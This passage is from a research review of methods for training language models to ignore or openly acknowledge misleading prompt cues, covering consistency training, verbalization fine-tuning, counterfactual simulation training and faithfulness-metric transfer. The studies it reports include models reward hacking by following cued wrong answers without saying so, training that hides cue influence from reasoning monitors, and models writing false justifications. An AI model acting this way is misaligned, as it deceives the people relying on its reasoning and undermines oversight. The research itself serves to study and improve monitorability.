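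This failure is surprising because the cue is of the same type as in training, often in similar words, and only its position has changed. Chua and colleagues had varied the position in their training data. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, BCT removed 93% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma and 55% on Llama. On Llama, however, the share it removed for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

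Smaller training details also mattered. BCT normally trains the model to predict the words of both the prompt and the response. A version that trained only on the response, with no ordinary instructions mixed in and a learning rate ten times higher, cut Gemma's following of held-out cues to 19%. It also removed 85% of the effect of cues at the end of the prompt, even though every cue in its training came at the start. This version still made correct cues ineffective, and it lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. But it shows that weak transfer in one implementation of BCT is not a limit of the method itself.

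#### The same attention heads

Training could make a model more resistant to cues by removing the mechanism that carries a cue's influence to the answer, or by weakening that mechanism's effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* identified a few attention heads that carry most of this influence. Some attend to the letter the cue favours, and others pass the cue's influence on to the answer.

For questions on which a cue still misled the trained models, Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of these heads (seven in Gemma and three in Llama) with their output when the prompt has no cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method. The same replacement corrected 82% of errors in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

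Most of the remaining errors involved held-out cues, which the training had affected less, so it is unsurprising that these errors still depended on the same heads. The results for the trained cue are more informative. The replacement corrected 72% to 97% of the errors on that cue, though some of these percentages are based on very few errors.

To find out which part of the network had changed, the researchers copied attention weights from a trained model into the original one, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. The most likely explanation is that these methods reduce how much of the cue reaches the circuit and leave the circuit in place. That would fit the position results, since a cue in an unfamiliar position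 could still reach heads able to use it.

An intact circuit might also make the improvement easy to undo. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models for 125 steps on ordinary instructions, and all of them then followed the trained cue more often. On Gemma, the rate after BCT rose from 12% to 19%. But the same fine-tuning raised the original model's rate from 49% to 59%. After subtracting this general drift, Gupta and colleagues found no clear sign that any method's gains had worn off. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions does not reward a model for following cues, so this was a milder test than reinforcement learning with a reward the model can exploit by following them.

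### Whether ignoring a cue makes reasoning more faithful

Chua and colleagues argue that faithfulness requires consistency, because they define faithfulness by counterfactual simulation, meaning whether a reader can use the model's reasoning to predict its answers when the prompt changes. The paragraph about shrinking ice fails that test because it leads the reader to predict the wrong answer once the professor is removed. After successful training, the model reasons that ice expands and picks B with or without the professor, so the reader predicts correctly.

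BCT also reduces biased reasoning that a careful reader would not catch by checking each step for logical errors. Chua and colleagues read 971 chains of thought about general knowledge questions and rated how coherent the reasoning was when it followed a cue. In the original model, 27.2% of all responses argued coherently for the cued wrong answer. This fell to 15.1% after BCT and 21.9% in the control.

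But consistency is not enough for faithfulness, since a model that memorized B could write the same paragraph about expanding ice with or without the professor. Another experiment by Chua and colleagues also suggests that the training acts mainly on the answer. They applied BCT only to responses without reasoning, then tested the model with reasoning. The biased reasoning rate on held-out cues was 30%, close to the 27% after the full training, so most of the gain did not depend on showing the model how to reason when a cue is present.

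Undetected influence is the rate at which a cue influences answers, multiplied by the rate at which the model fails to acknowledge it. If we use the biased reasoning rate as the influence rate, a user's suggestion had an undetected influence on about 0.96 × 23% = 22% of answers before training, when the model acknowledged it 4% of the time. After training, the model never acknowledged the suggestion, and the figure was 1 × 3% = 3%. The whole improvement came from the suggestion influencing fewer answers. The held-out cues still had an average effect of 27 percentage points, and the model acknowledged them almost as rarely as before.

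BCT may train models not to mention cues. Its target responses come from prompts without a cue, so none of them mentions one. The training equally discourages "I lean towards A because the professor does" and "the professor says A, but ice expands, so the answer is B", even though the second openly and correctly rejects the cue.

Imran and colleagues tested whether BCT also makes models less likely to mention a cue when it still changes their answer. They used BCT to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to ignore arguments for a wrong option. Among responses that had switched to the cued option, they counted how many mentioned the cue at all. In both models, BCT substantially reduced mentions of the trained cue and, on average, of the five held-out cues. Control training on uncued prompts did not have this effect. A monitor that looks for signs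 of outside influence would therefore find fewer of them after BCT, even for cues not used in training.

Chance probably accounts for part of the drop in how often responses mention cues. The test questions were extremely hard, and the researchers sampled one response per prompt, so some answers must have switched to the cued option by chance. If training weakens a cue, chance switches make up a larger share of the remaining switches, and a response has less reason to mention a cue that did not affect its answer. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because mentions of held-out cues fell even though BCT did not reduce GPT-OSS's average tendency to follow them.

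RMCT largely avoided the problem. It reduced cue following on held-out cues at least as much as BCT and did not significantly reduce mentions of any of them. On GPT-OSS, mentions of held-out cues rose on average, but mentions of the trained cue fell. Leaving the text out of the reward seems to help but does not guarantee that the text stays informative. The size of the reduction in cue following is also uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues reran RMCT on Llama in the original setup, switches towards the answer favoured by the trained cue fell from 65% to 36%, compared with about 14% in the original evaluation logs.

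The measure counts any reference to the cue, so a stable rate of mentions does not mean that the model admits to being influenced. RMCT at best preserves whatever openness the model already had. Imran and colleagues point out that a developer could add a second reward for mentioning a detected cue and weight it against the reward for ignoring the cue.

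## Training models to acknowledge cues

A developer can also train the model to acknowledge a cue's influence without trying to reduce it. The bottle reasoning might then end, "Ice expands, so I would answer B, but the professor says A and I will go with that." The answer is still wrong, but a reader can see why the model gave it and what it would have answered otherwise. Siegel and Turpin, writing for the data company Scale AI, describe the aim as transparent behaviour instead of perfect behaviour.

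### Verbalization fine-tuning

Turpin and colleagues designed verbalization fine-tuning (VFT) as preparation for reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. If graders tend to favour whatever a professor says, a model can earn more reward by agreeing with professors than by reasoning well. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend. Models often do it without mentioning it in their reasoning. VFT tries to change that in four steps:

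1. The model answers questions with and without a cue that favours a wrong option.
2. If the cue changed the answer and the reasoning did not acknowledge it, a second model (Claude Sonnet 4) writes a corrected version. It takes the reasoning the first model wrote without the cue and makes small edits, so that the text gives the cue as the reason and ends with the cued answer.
3. If the cue did not change the answer, the researchers pair the cued prompt with the reasoning the model wrote without the cue, as in BCT.
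4. They fine-tune the model on both kinds of example, mixed with some ordinary prompts and responses.

The edits start from uncued reasoning because a cue often distorts the reasoning that follows it. In one training example, the model without the cue had chosen option C, arguing that a state law on trade with Cuba was unconstitutional because it interfered with federal authority. The cued prompt made it look as if the model had already answered B. Claude edited the reasoning to play down the conflict with federal authority, give the earlier answer as the reason for doing so, and conclude with B.

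Turpin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on questions from MMLU. They randomly picked two of seven cues for VFT, a black square beside an option and a wrong answer planted in an earlier turn. The other five were a professor's opinion, a worked example that gives a wrong answer to the question being asked, an answer hidden in metadata, code that checks for a particular answer, and a message saying the model has gained unauthorized access to the answer. Llama almost never acknowledged a cue unprompted, so nearly all the acknowledgements in its training data came from Claude.

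Turpin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with all seven cues to train both the original Llama and a Llama that had first gone through BCT on the same two cues. On the 90% of prompts that contained a cue, the model earned a reward only for choosing the cued wrong option. On the rest, it earned a reward for the correct answer.

Their main measure is the effective cue influence rate, which is the undetected influence defined earlier: the share of all answers that a cue sways without an acknowledgement. After reinforcement learning, cues swayed nearly every answer of the VFT model, and it acknowledged 94% of these cases:

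effective cue influence rate = (1 − 0.94) × 100% = 6%

The table gives averages for the five cues that were not part of VFT or BCT.

| | Original Llama | BCT | VFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement rate before reinforcement learning | 8% | 4% | 43% |
| Acknowledgement rate afterwards | 11% | 1% | 94% |
| Effective cue influence rate before reinforcement learning | 9% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Effective cue influence rate afterwards | 88% | 99% | 6% |

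The VFT model failed to acknowledge a cue's influence in about 6% of its answers both before and after reinforcement learning. But that training raised the share of answers swayed by cues from about 10 or 11% to almost 100%. The model therefore acknowledged the cue in fewer than half of the swayed answers before reinforcement learning, and in nearly all of them afterwards.

The VFT model's acknowledgements rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward depended only on the final answer. Turpin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model already mentioned the cue in many of the responses that followed it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text comes before a rewarded answer, so the training could strengthen that habit. In the original Llama, rewarded responses almost always left the cue out of their reasoning, and the training strengthened that instead. All three models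 changed in the direction this explanation predicts, or hardly changed, but the experiment did not test the explanation separately.

#### Cues that never earned a reward

The five cues in the table had appeared thousands of times during reinforcement learning, so Turpin and colleagues repeated the experiment with three of them left out of training: the unauthorized access message, the answer-checking code and the wrong worked example. Reinforcement learning on the other four cues still made all three models follow the omitted cues more often, with influence rates of around 70%.

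On these cues, the VFT model had an acknowledgement rate of 74%. Its effective cue influence rate was 15%, compared with 63% for the original Llama and 66% after BCT. (The VFT model's average rates imply 19%, so the published 15% was probably calculated cue by cue.) This is the study's best evidence of transfer, because neither stage of training included the three cues. However, they resemble the training cues in that each simply points to one option. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that VFT might fail for complex or unusual exploits, because a model is unlikely to describe those on its own.

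#### Whether the acknowledgements carry information

A model could reach 94% by acknowledging every cue, whether or not it had any effect. The VFT model was not doing this before reinforcement learning, since 97% of the time when a held-out cue had not affected its answer, it did not claim that the cue had influenced it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of this figure and the acknowledgement rate, was 68%, where 50% is chance. Balanced accuracy rose to 77% during reinforcement learning but fell to 57% by the end, when the model was acknowledging a cue almost every time.

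The final figure of 94% shows that a monitor would have caught most of the cue-driven answers, but not that the model was still distinguishing these from other answers. By then the cues swayed nearly every answer, so there were hardly any unaffected answers on which to catch a false acknowledgement, and acknowledging every cue was the best policy. The evidence that the model could distinguish the two kinds of answer comes from earlier in training.

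The acknowledgements also became less informative after reinforcement learning. Before it, the model usually named the option it would otherwise have chosen. In one response, it wrote that its analysis clearly favoured B but that the answer-checking code prompted it towards D. Afterwards, it tended to write only statements like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C". This still alerts a reader to the hint, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without it.

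Some responses that counted as acknowledgements were evasive. Asked which company engages customers best online, the VFT model noted that Wholefoods had a limited online presence. It then mentioned that the given answer was Wholefoods and suggested that a Stanford professor might see the limited presence as a deliberate choice. The response presents the professor as a source of the answer, but much of it is a new argument for that answer. Turpin and colleagues say they counted ambiguous cases as acknowledgements.

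After reinforcement learning, similar language also appeared in answers to prompts that contained no cue. In one answer, the model wrote that it was biased towards an option because it had considered that option first. The model might have made this up, which would cause a false alarm in a monitor, or the claim might be true. Models do favour options because of their position, and training on planted earlier answers could have taught the model to report this bias.

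VFT lowered accuracy on uncued questions from 73% to 70%, and BCT lowered it to 71%. Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy more, to 63% for the VFT model, 65% for the original Llama and 60% for the BCT model.

### Counterfactual simulation training

VFT uses a judge to decide whether the text acknowledges the cue. Hase and Potts instead check whether the text lets an observer predict what the model would do without the cue. In their counterfactual simulation training (CST), the observer is a language model that they call a simulator. On the bottle question, CST would work as follows:

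1. The model answers the question with the professor's line and again without it. It picks A the first time and B the second.
2. The simulator reads the cued prompt, the reasoning and the answer A, and predicts the answer to the uncued prompt. After the paragraph about shrinking ice, it wrongly predicts A.
3. Because the prediction was wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. The new version argues for B, says that the professor's opinion has changed the answer, and ends with A. If the simulator still predicts wrongly, the copy tries again, up to ten times.
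4. Training makes the rewritten response more probable and the original response less probable. The whole process then repeats for up to six rounds.

When a cue has not changed the answer, any rewriting adds a statement that the cue had no influence. The model thus sees examples of both admitting and denying influence. The loss for a pair of responses is:

loss = −w × log p(faithful response) − 0.4 × w × log(1 − p(unfaithful response) + ε)

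Here p is the probability the model assigns to a response, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight w goes up to 5 when the reasoning determines whether the prediction is right. Hase and Potts check this with a second simulator that sees only the answer.

In one of their examples, the prompt quotes the biologist Robert Sapolsky as favouring answer B to a question about arson. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B mentioned Sapolsky, noted that his field was neuroscience, and argued for B on legal grounds. After training, it argued for A and said it would answer A, but then explained that it was deferring to Sapolsky. Both responses mention him, but only the second shows that the model would have picked A without him.

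#### New cues and new datasets

Hase and Potts report G-mean, introduced earlier, which also penalizes false alarms. A G-mean of 81%, for instance, could mean catching 70% of the swayed answers with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Unlike the effective cue influence rate, G-mean doesn't improve just because cues sway fewer answers.

The six training cues were mostly fake answer keys, marks beside an option and professors' opinions. The six held-out cues included a user whose boss was threatening to fire them, something the user had learned in school, and a ouija board's answer. Qwen3-235B's G-mean on MMLU questions rose from 34% to 72% on the training cues and from 35% to 70% on the held-out cues, so nearly all of the gain carried over. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family also started at 35% on the held-out cues but reached only 61%.

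Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because some answers change at random and a model can't truthfully attribute those changes to a cue. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answers changed 16% of the time on average with a held-out cue, but two samples without a cue also disagreed 4% of the time.

The rewriting step contributed a good deal to this transfer. Hase and Potts compared it with reinforcement learning toward the same goal, which sampled eight responses per question and rewarded those from which the simulator predicted correctly. On held-out cues, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning alone. Rewriting was also about five times faster, even though Hase and Potts had chosen the simulator that best suited reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen acknowledgements that the model happens to write, whereas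 rewriting supplies one in nearly every case. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed its length.

To test new datasets, Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU with cues and measured its G-mean elsewhere.

| Dataset | Before CST | After CST |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (trained) | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC, science questions | 54.7% | 89.8% |
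| ETHICS, everyday moral judgements | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA, medical board exams | 24.7% | 71.8% |

The gain was larger on MedQA than on the training dataset, mainly because the model's starting score there was much lower. CST usually lowered accuracy by only one or two points.

In a direct comparison on gpt-oss-120b, CST raised G-mean by 27 points and VFT raised it by 5. CST had an advantage because G-mean is based on the simulator's predictions, which CST's training optimizes. Hase and Potts also did not follow either method with reinforcement learning, the setting VFT was designed for.

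#### Cues against an option

CST did much worse with cues suggesting that an option is wrong, such as a code comment that labels it incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four such cues and tested it on new questions with the same four. Its G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. The cues did affect the model's answers, changing 18% of them, compared with 22% for the ordinary training cues.

Hase and Potts describe this as a failure to generalize to dissuading cues, but the test included no new type of cue. Although the model fitted the training data perfectly, it failed on new questions with the same cues, which required the least generalization. The simulator could make correct predictions from the training responses, so the rewritten text must have been clear enough. The model may have memorized which training questions the cues affected without learning to recognize the effect on a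 new question.

They suspect the cause is language models' well-known difficulty with negation. A model that openly defers to a professor who favours A may still fail to acknowledge the influence of a comment that rules out B, even when A and B are the only options and both cues support the same answer.

#### Questions about the same subject

A second version of CST uses no cues. A language model writes a related question, and the simulator has to predict how the model being trained will answer it, based on that model's reasoning on the original question. In one example, the original question was whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. gpt-oss-120b answered no and reasoned that he might be on a street. The related question put him on a mountain trail. The simulator predicted that the answer would change, but the model still answered no.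 After training, the model's reasoning on the original question was that he might just be standing there, and the simulator predicted correctly.

This version improved predictions by only about 2 points, and part of that gain came from more predictable answers, as described earlier. On MMLU, predictions became slightly less accurate. Part of the problem was a shortage of good training examples. Rewriting succeeded for nearly every cue, but for only 70% to 80% of the related questions, even after ten attempts. On MMLU it was also hard to find related questions whose answers the simulator couldn't already predict.

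People usually want an explanation to show how the model thinks about a subject, and the test with related questions comes closer to measuring that. Training on cues did not improve results on related questions, or the reverse. A model can therefore become very good at acknowledging that it is deferring to the professor while its explanation of why bottles crack stays as unreliable as before.

#### Influences the model cannot foresee

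Hase and Potts also swapped the two prompts, so that the model answered the plain question and the simulator predicted its answer when a cue was added. To help the simulator, the model had to say how it would react to a cue it had not seen. It learned to do this, but it had to guess which of the six cues to discuss. If it explained how it would treat a comment in the code and the other prompt quoted a professor, the explanation did not help the simulator.

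This test was unusually hard because no model could list every line that somebody might add to a prompt. The same difficulty may help explain the small gains on related questions, where the change could be almost anything. It also matters for ordinary prompts such as loan applications, where dozens of details might affect a decision and none stands out as a cue. CST trains a model to report the influence of a conspicuous addition, which is easier than working out which ordinary details mattered.

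The main experiments also used only questions with two options. If an explanation says that a cue changed the answer, a simulator can infer that the original answer was the other option. With four options, the model would also have to name its original choice, which the VFT model largely stopped doing after reinforcement learning.

### Training on a wider range of influences

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, argue for broader training data, citing the similar held-out cues in the VFT study and the two-option questions in CST. Their training set covers answer cues, relevant new evidence, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, and incentives to deceive, with multiple-choice, numerical and open-ended answers. They trained models in three ways, including fine-tuning on reasoning that describes how the model used or rejected the added text. On a benchmark with twelve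 kinds of added influence, all three methods generally made that influence easier for a monitor to detect. The training set and the benchmark both include answer cues, so the benchmark only partly tests transfer.

Fu and colleagues also found a problem with how such studies count detections. Suppose a model picks A in 40% of its responses when the professor favours A and in 10% when he is absent. Some of the A answers in the first group would have occurred anyway, and a monitor may get credit for detecting his influence on those. At least this share of them is due to him:

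caused share = (rate with the cue − rate without it) ÷ rate with the cue = (40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

If the monitor reports his influence in 60% of the A answers, its detection rate on the answers he really caused lies between two bounds:

lower bound = (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 47%

upper bound = 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 80%

A common measure of monitorability reports only the upper bound. For one small Qwen model on logic questions with answer cues, training raised the upper-bound score by 12 points and lowered the lower-bound score by 6. The bounds diverge like this when the cue causes a smaller share of the answers and the monitor's detection rate stays about the same. A training method can therefore appear to improve detection just because the cue influences the model's answers less.

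Some evidence suggests that training a model to admit one kind of thing can make it more likely to admit quite different things. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes when asked about them. The researchers then gave the model a hidden objective to pursue alongside a user's task. When questioned, it tended to confess the objective, despite instructions that pressed it to keep the objective secret. The model was answering direct questions, so these results don't show that it would volunteer such information in its chain of thought.

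### Ignoring or acknowledging

A model that ignores the professor's suggestion protects everyone who uses its answer, while one that follows the suggestion and says so protects only people who read the reasoning or use a monitor that does. Anwar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between revelation, where the behaviour stays the same but the reasoning now exposes it, and replacement, where both the behaviour and the reasoning change.

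Which approach leaves less undetected influence depends on how strong the cues are. Held-out cues swayed about 10% of the original Llama's answers, and the acknowledgement rate was 8%. At those rates, lowering the influence rate by one point would remove about 0.9 points of undetected influence, while raising the acknowledgement rate by one point would remove only 0.1 points. This is why BCT left less undetected influence than VFT before reinforcement learning (2.5% against 6%). If cues sway nearly every answer, raising the acknowledgement rate by one point removes about one point of undetected influence.

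Each approach has drawbacks. Gupta and colleagues found that models that learn to ignore cues also ignore correct ones, and Imran and colleagues found that BCT makes models less likely to mention the cues that still sway them. CST avoids the first problem because it doesn't train the model to trust or distrust a professor. A doctor's correct suggestion can still influence the answer, as long as the model acknowledges that influence.

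But training a model to acknowledge cues can also teach it to follow them. Each response that Claude edited for VFT ends with the wrong answer that the cue favours, and VFT slightly increased the influence of cues. In CST, a weight above 5 could do the same, since the model followed a cue in most of the examples that receive it. Turpin and colleagues also warn that in tasks too complex to exploit without written reasoning, a model that is used to discussing exploits might discover some that it would otherwise have missed.

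The reinforcement learning experiment strongly favours acknowledgement, but it was the worst case for BCT because it rewarded the model for doing exactly what BCT had trained it not to do. Nothing discouraged acknowledgements. If later training rewarded correct answers to prompts with misleading cues, a model that ignored cues would already be earning the reward. Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did not clearly undo the gains from consistency training. Acknowledgements could disappear if a developer penalized them, and Turpin and colleagues warn against training a model on the verdicts of a monitor that reads its reasoning. Neither they nor Hase and Potts tested whether acknowledgement survives ordinary fine-tuning.

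The value of a high acknowledgement rate also depends on its use. A developer who wants to filter out individual bad answers needs something like the VFT model's 94%, but a few honest responses are enough to discover that the reward is flawed. At the original Llama's 11%, reading 50 cue-driven responses would give a better than 99% chance of finding at least one acknowledgement, if acknowledgements were spread evenly. At the 1% left after BCT, the chance would be about 40%. Reading more responses would not have helped for three of the five cues, including the professor, because the BCT model never acknowledged their influence.

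A developer could try training a model both to resist misleading cues and to mention them anyway. BCT's examples work against this, but CST's examples for unaffected answers have a better format because they include an explicit statement that the cue has not changed the answer.

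## Training on one faithfulness test and scoring on the others

Most of the training methods described so far use cues, and researchers have tested them mainly on other cues. Sun and colleagues used a procedure they call FaithMATE to find out whether gains carry over to other kinds of test. They trained models on one faithfulness test at a time and scored each model on six: the four perturbation tests, the unlearning test and Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, which compares how the input contributes to the answer and to the reasoning.

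### How FaithMATE works

Sun and colleagues had a model write 40 chains of thought for each question, then used one faithfulness test to select the best and worst for training. They did this for every combination of five tests, two training methods (supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization), three small open models and two multiple-choice datasets, which produced 60 trained models. The models were Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The datasets were OpenBookQA, which pairs school science questions with a relevant fact, and LogiQA, which contains logic puzzles. The researchers used CC-SHAP only for scoring because it was too slow for training.

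Perturbation scores measure how much the probability of the original answer falls when the reasoning is altered. Higher is better except on paraphrasing, where the ideal is zero. The original models score slightly below zero on paraphrasing, so a rise toward zero counts as an improvement. The early answering test here cuts off a third of the reasoning. In the added mistakes test, another model replaces a word with its opposite, so "most materials shrink" might become "most materials swell". The unlearning score is the share of reasoning steps that change the answer when the model unlearns them.

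Transfer is the trained model's score minus the original model's. Since perturbation scores run from −1 to 1, transfer could range from −2 to 2, but most values are within a few hundredths of zero. A transfer of 0.02 to early answering means that cutting the reasoning short lowers the probability of the original answer by 2 percentage points more than it did before training.

### One model in detail

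The table shows the results of training Llama on OpenBookQA with the added-mistakes test.

| Test | Original score | After preference optimization | 95% interval for the change | Change after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mistakes (trained) | 0.097 | 0.191 | +0.027 to +0.178 | +0.088 |
| Early answering | 0.121 | 0.119 | −0.042 to +0.036 | +0.050 |
| Filler tokens | 0.155 | 0.163 | −0.029 to +0.039 | +0.067 |
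| Paraphrasing | −0.022 | −0.038 | −0.050 to −0.007 | −0.058 |
| Unlearning | 0.225 | 0.235 | −0.012 to +0.030 | +0.019 |

Preference optimization nearly doubled the model's score on added mistakes. Swapping a word in the reasoning lowered the probability of the original answer by about 10 percentage points on average before training and by 19 after. But the model did not become clearly more sensitive to missing reasoning, and its paraphrasing score got worse, so it seems to have learned little beyond the test it trained on.

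Supervised fine-tuning on the same test also raised the early answering and filler-token scores, though it harmed paraphrasing even more. Much of that improvement probably had nothing to do with added mistakes. Fine-tuning Llama on OpenBookQA raised its early answering score by 0.03 to 0.06, whichever of the five tests Sun and colleagues used to pick the examples. Picking examples by their paraphrasing score raised it more (0.063) than picking them by their early answering score (0.050). Accuracy also rose by 5 to 9 points in all five runs, so the fine-tuning seems to have had a general effect. Measuring that effect would require a control model fine-tuned on randomly chosen chains, but the study compares trained models only with the original ones.

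### Transfer across all the models

The next table shows how many of the 12 runs improved each score. The runs cover three models, two datasets and two training methods. Brackets mark the test used in training.

| Trained on | Early answering | Filler tokens | Added mistakes | Paraphrasing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | (12) | 10 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Filler tokens | 10 | (10) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
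| Added mistakes | 8 | 9 | (9) | 4 | 9 |
| Paraphrasing | 10 | 9 | 7 | (12) | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 11 | 8 | 6 | (12) |

Training on a perturbation test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 runs. Training on one perturbation test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If scores moved at random, about 36 of each 72 would rise, so some transfer probably occurs, but it is unreliable. Transfer was most common between early answering and filler tokens (20 of 24 cases), which both take reasoning away. For the other pairs of perturbation tests, scores improved in 76 of 120 cases.

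These counts ignore the size of each rise. Training on one perturbation test raised scores on the other three by an average of 0.004 to 0.018, depending on the training test and the dataset. Sun and colleagues published confidence intervals for two of the six combinations of model and dataset. Of the 80 transfer results for those two combinations, 53 are clear rises, 14 are clear falls and 13 could be either. The intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

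Results also varied widely between models, which the total of 40 out of 48 doesn't show. Five of the eight failures came from Gemma on LogiQA, where most perturbation training made the unlearning score clearly worse.

Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning test as the more reliable one to train on. Counting CC-SHAP with the perturbation tests, they report that unlearning training improved 24 of 30 scores on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The LogiQA count excludes one Llama run, in which all four perturbation scores fell, because its results were exceptionally poor. Including that run makes the LogiQA count 24 of 30. On the perturbation tests alone, unlearning training improved 36 of 48 scores, while training on the perturbation tests improved 40 of 48 unlearning scores. The average gains also show no advantage for unlearning training. On OpenBookQA, it raised perturbation scores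 by 0.007, while training on the perturbation tests raised the other perturbation scores by 0.004 to 0.013.

The unlearning test takes about 20 minutes per example, compared with 0.04 seconds for the filler-token test. On both datasets, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score about four fifths as much as training on the unlearning test itself. This might be because both tests measure the same kind of dependence on the reasoning, or because filler-token training makes the model's answers easier to change. Filler-token training rewards a model for being less sure of its answer when the reasoning is missing, and in Tutek and colleagues' procedure, which Sun and colleagues follow, the model answers without any reasoning after the unlearning. Unlearning anything is more likely to change an answer the model is less sure of.

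CC-SHAP gives somewhat better evidence of a broader change. Scores rose in 53 of the 59 runs counted, by about 0.02 on average. Because the test leaves the reasoning intact, a model can't improve its score by learning to recognize damaged text. The rise could still be a general effect of further training.

Sun and colleagues left out cue tests because the results depend so much on how a judge identifies acknowledgements, so their experiments can't show whether a model trained on filler tokens would be more likely to mention the professor. Hase and Potts found no transfer between cues and questions on the same subject, which is a reason to doubt that it would be.

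### Sensitivity against invariance

Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 runs, including all six on OpenBookQA. The added-mistakes test rewards a model for changing its answer when one word changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping its answer when many words change. A model that follows the meaning can do both. In the bottle reasoning, replacing "shrink" with "swell" changes the argument, but replacing it with "contract" does not. A model that has only learned to lose confidence when text looks edited will react to both replacements.

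The results mostly fit the second description. Training raised the added-mistakes score in nine of the 12 runs, but the paraphrasing score fell in seven of those nine.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the conflict may run in only one direction. On this view, a model must be stable under rewording before it can respond properly to changes in meaning, so training for stability helps with the other tests, but training for sensitivity can undermine stability. On OpenBookQA, paraphrasing training improved the other perturbation scores in 14 of 18 cases, more than any other perturbation training did. On LogiQA, it improved them in 12 of 18 cases and tied for last place, so support for the suggestion is weak.

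The falls could also have come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, though Sun and colleagues checked ten of Gemma's chains that had lost points and found that the paraphrases generally kept it. The results probably differ between datasets partly because the original models had less room to improve on OpenBookQA. Their paraphrasing scores there were already within 0.03 of the ideal, and training on other perturbation tests improved them in only 6 of 18 cases. On LogiQA the scores started between 0.04 and 0.16 below the ideal, and improved in 13 of 18 cases.

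### What changed in the reasoning

Sun and colleagues also read the Qwen chains of thought on OpenBookQA whose scores had risen most. They listed the 20 largest gains on each perturbation test. Together the lists covered 27 questions, 15 of which appeared on two or more lists. In many of these cases, the original reasoning had not supported the model's answer, and after training it did. For example, when asked what decaying vegetation makes possible, Qwen originally wrote that gasoline had no specific link to decaying vegetation but still chose gas-powered motors. After training, it explained that gasoline comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation. Its early answering score on this question rose from −0.14 to 0.99.

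Reasoning can agree more closely with the answer after training without being more faithful. On another question, about which wheel would stop a car fastest, Qwen first reasoned that dry brake pads gave the most friction but chose the wheel with wet pads. After training, it still chose the wet pads but argued that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. Its early answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The model may have used this false claim to reach its answer, or it may have written the claim to justify an answer it had already picked. Early answering can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

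Eight of the other 12 questions were on the list only because of the added-mistakes test. The model answered these correctly both before and after training, but its average reasoning length fell from 899 characters to 730. When a chain of thought makes each point only once, the model has less correct text to rely on if another model corrupts a word. The training did not shorten reasoning in general, though. On LogiQA, Qwen's reasoning originally averaged 284 tokens. The average stayed between 271 and 289 after training on four of the five tests, and rose to 324 after training on the filler-tokens test.

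Average scores on the unlearning test and the perturbation tests often rose together, but the largest gains came from mostly different questions. The 20 questions that gained most on the unlearning test included only one to three of those on the corresponding list for each perturbation test. Some of the chains of thought for these 20 questions had barely changed on the surface, while others tied the given fact more explicitly to the options.

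### Merging trained models

Since each test seems to capture something different, Sun and colleagues tried combining models that had trained on different tests. They took the change that each kind of training had made to the original model's weights and added two such changes together:

merged weights = original weights + λ × (w₁ × first change + w₂ × second change)

Here w₁ and w₂ set the share of each change, and λ sets the overall strength. No further training takes place. The table gives some of the results for Llama on OpenBookQA after preference optimization.

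| Model | Early answering | Filler tokens | Added mistakes | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.155 | 0.097 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.154 | 0.122 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.138 | −0.011 |
| Early answering and filler tokens merged | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.226 | −0.040 |
| Early answering and added mistakes merged | 0.307 | 0.308 | 0.331 | −0.025 |
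| Added mistakes and paraphrasing merged | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.226 | −0.040 |

Merging had a much larger effect than either kind of training alone. Training on early answering had raised the early answering score by 0.03, and training on filler tokens had raised it by 0.05, but the merged model gained 0.26. All six merged pairs of Llama models beat the original on the three tests that reward sensitivity, including tests that neither model in the pair had trained on.

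All six merged models also did worse than the original on paraphrasing, even the three that included a model trained on it. The models trained on early answering and on filler tokens had each improved on paraphrasing, but merging the two produced a model that did worse than the original. Sun and colleagues point out that training on paraphrasing moves the weights in nearly the opposite direction from the other training, so the changes may partly cancel. The overall pattern also looks like that of a model that reacts more strongly to any edit, whether or not the edit changes the meaning.

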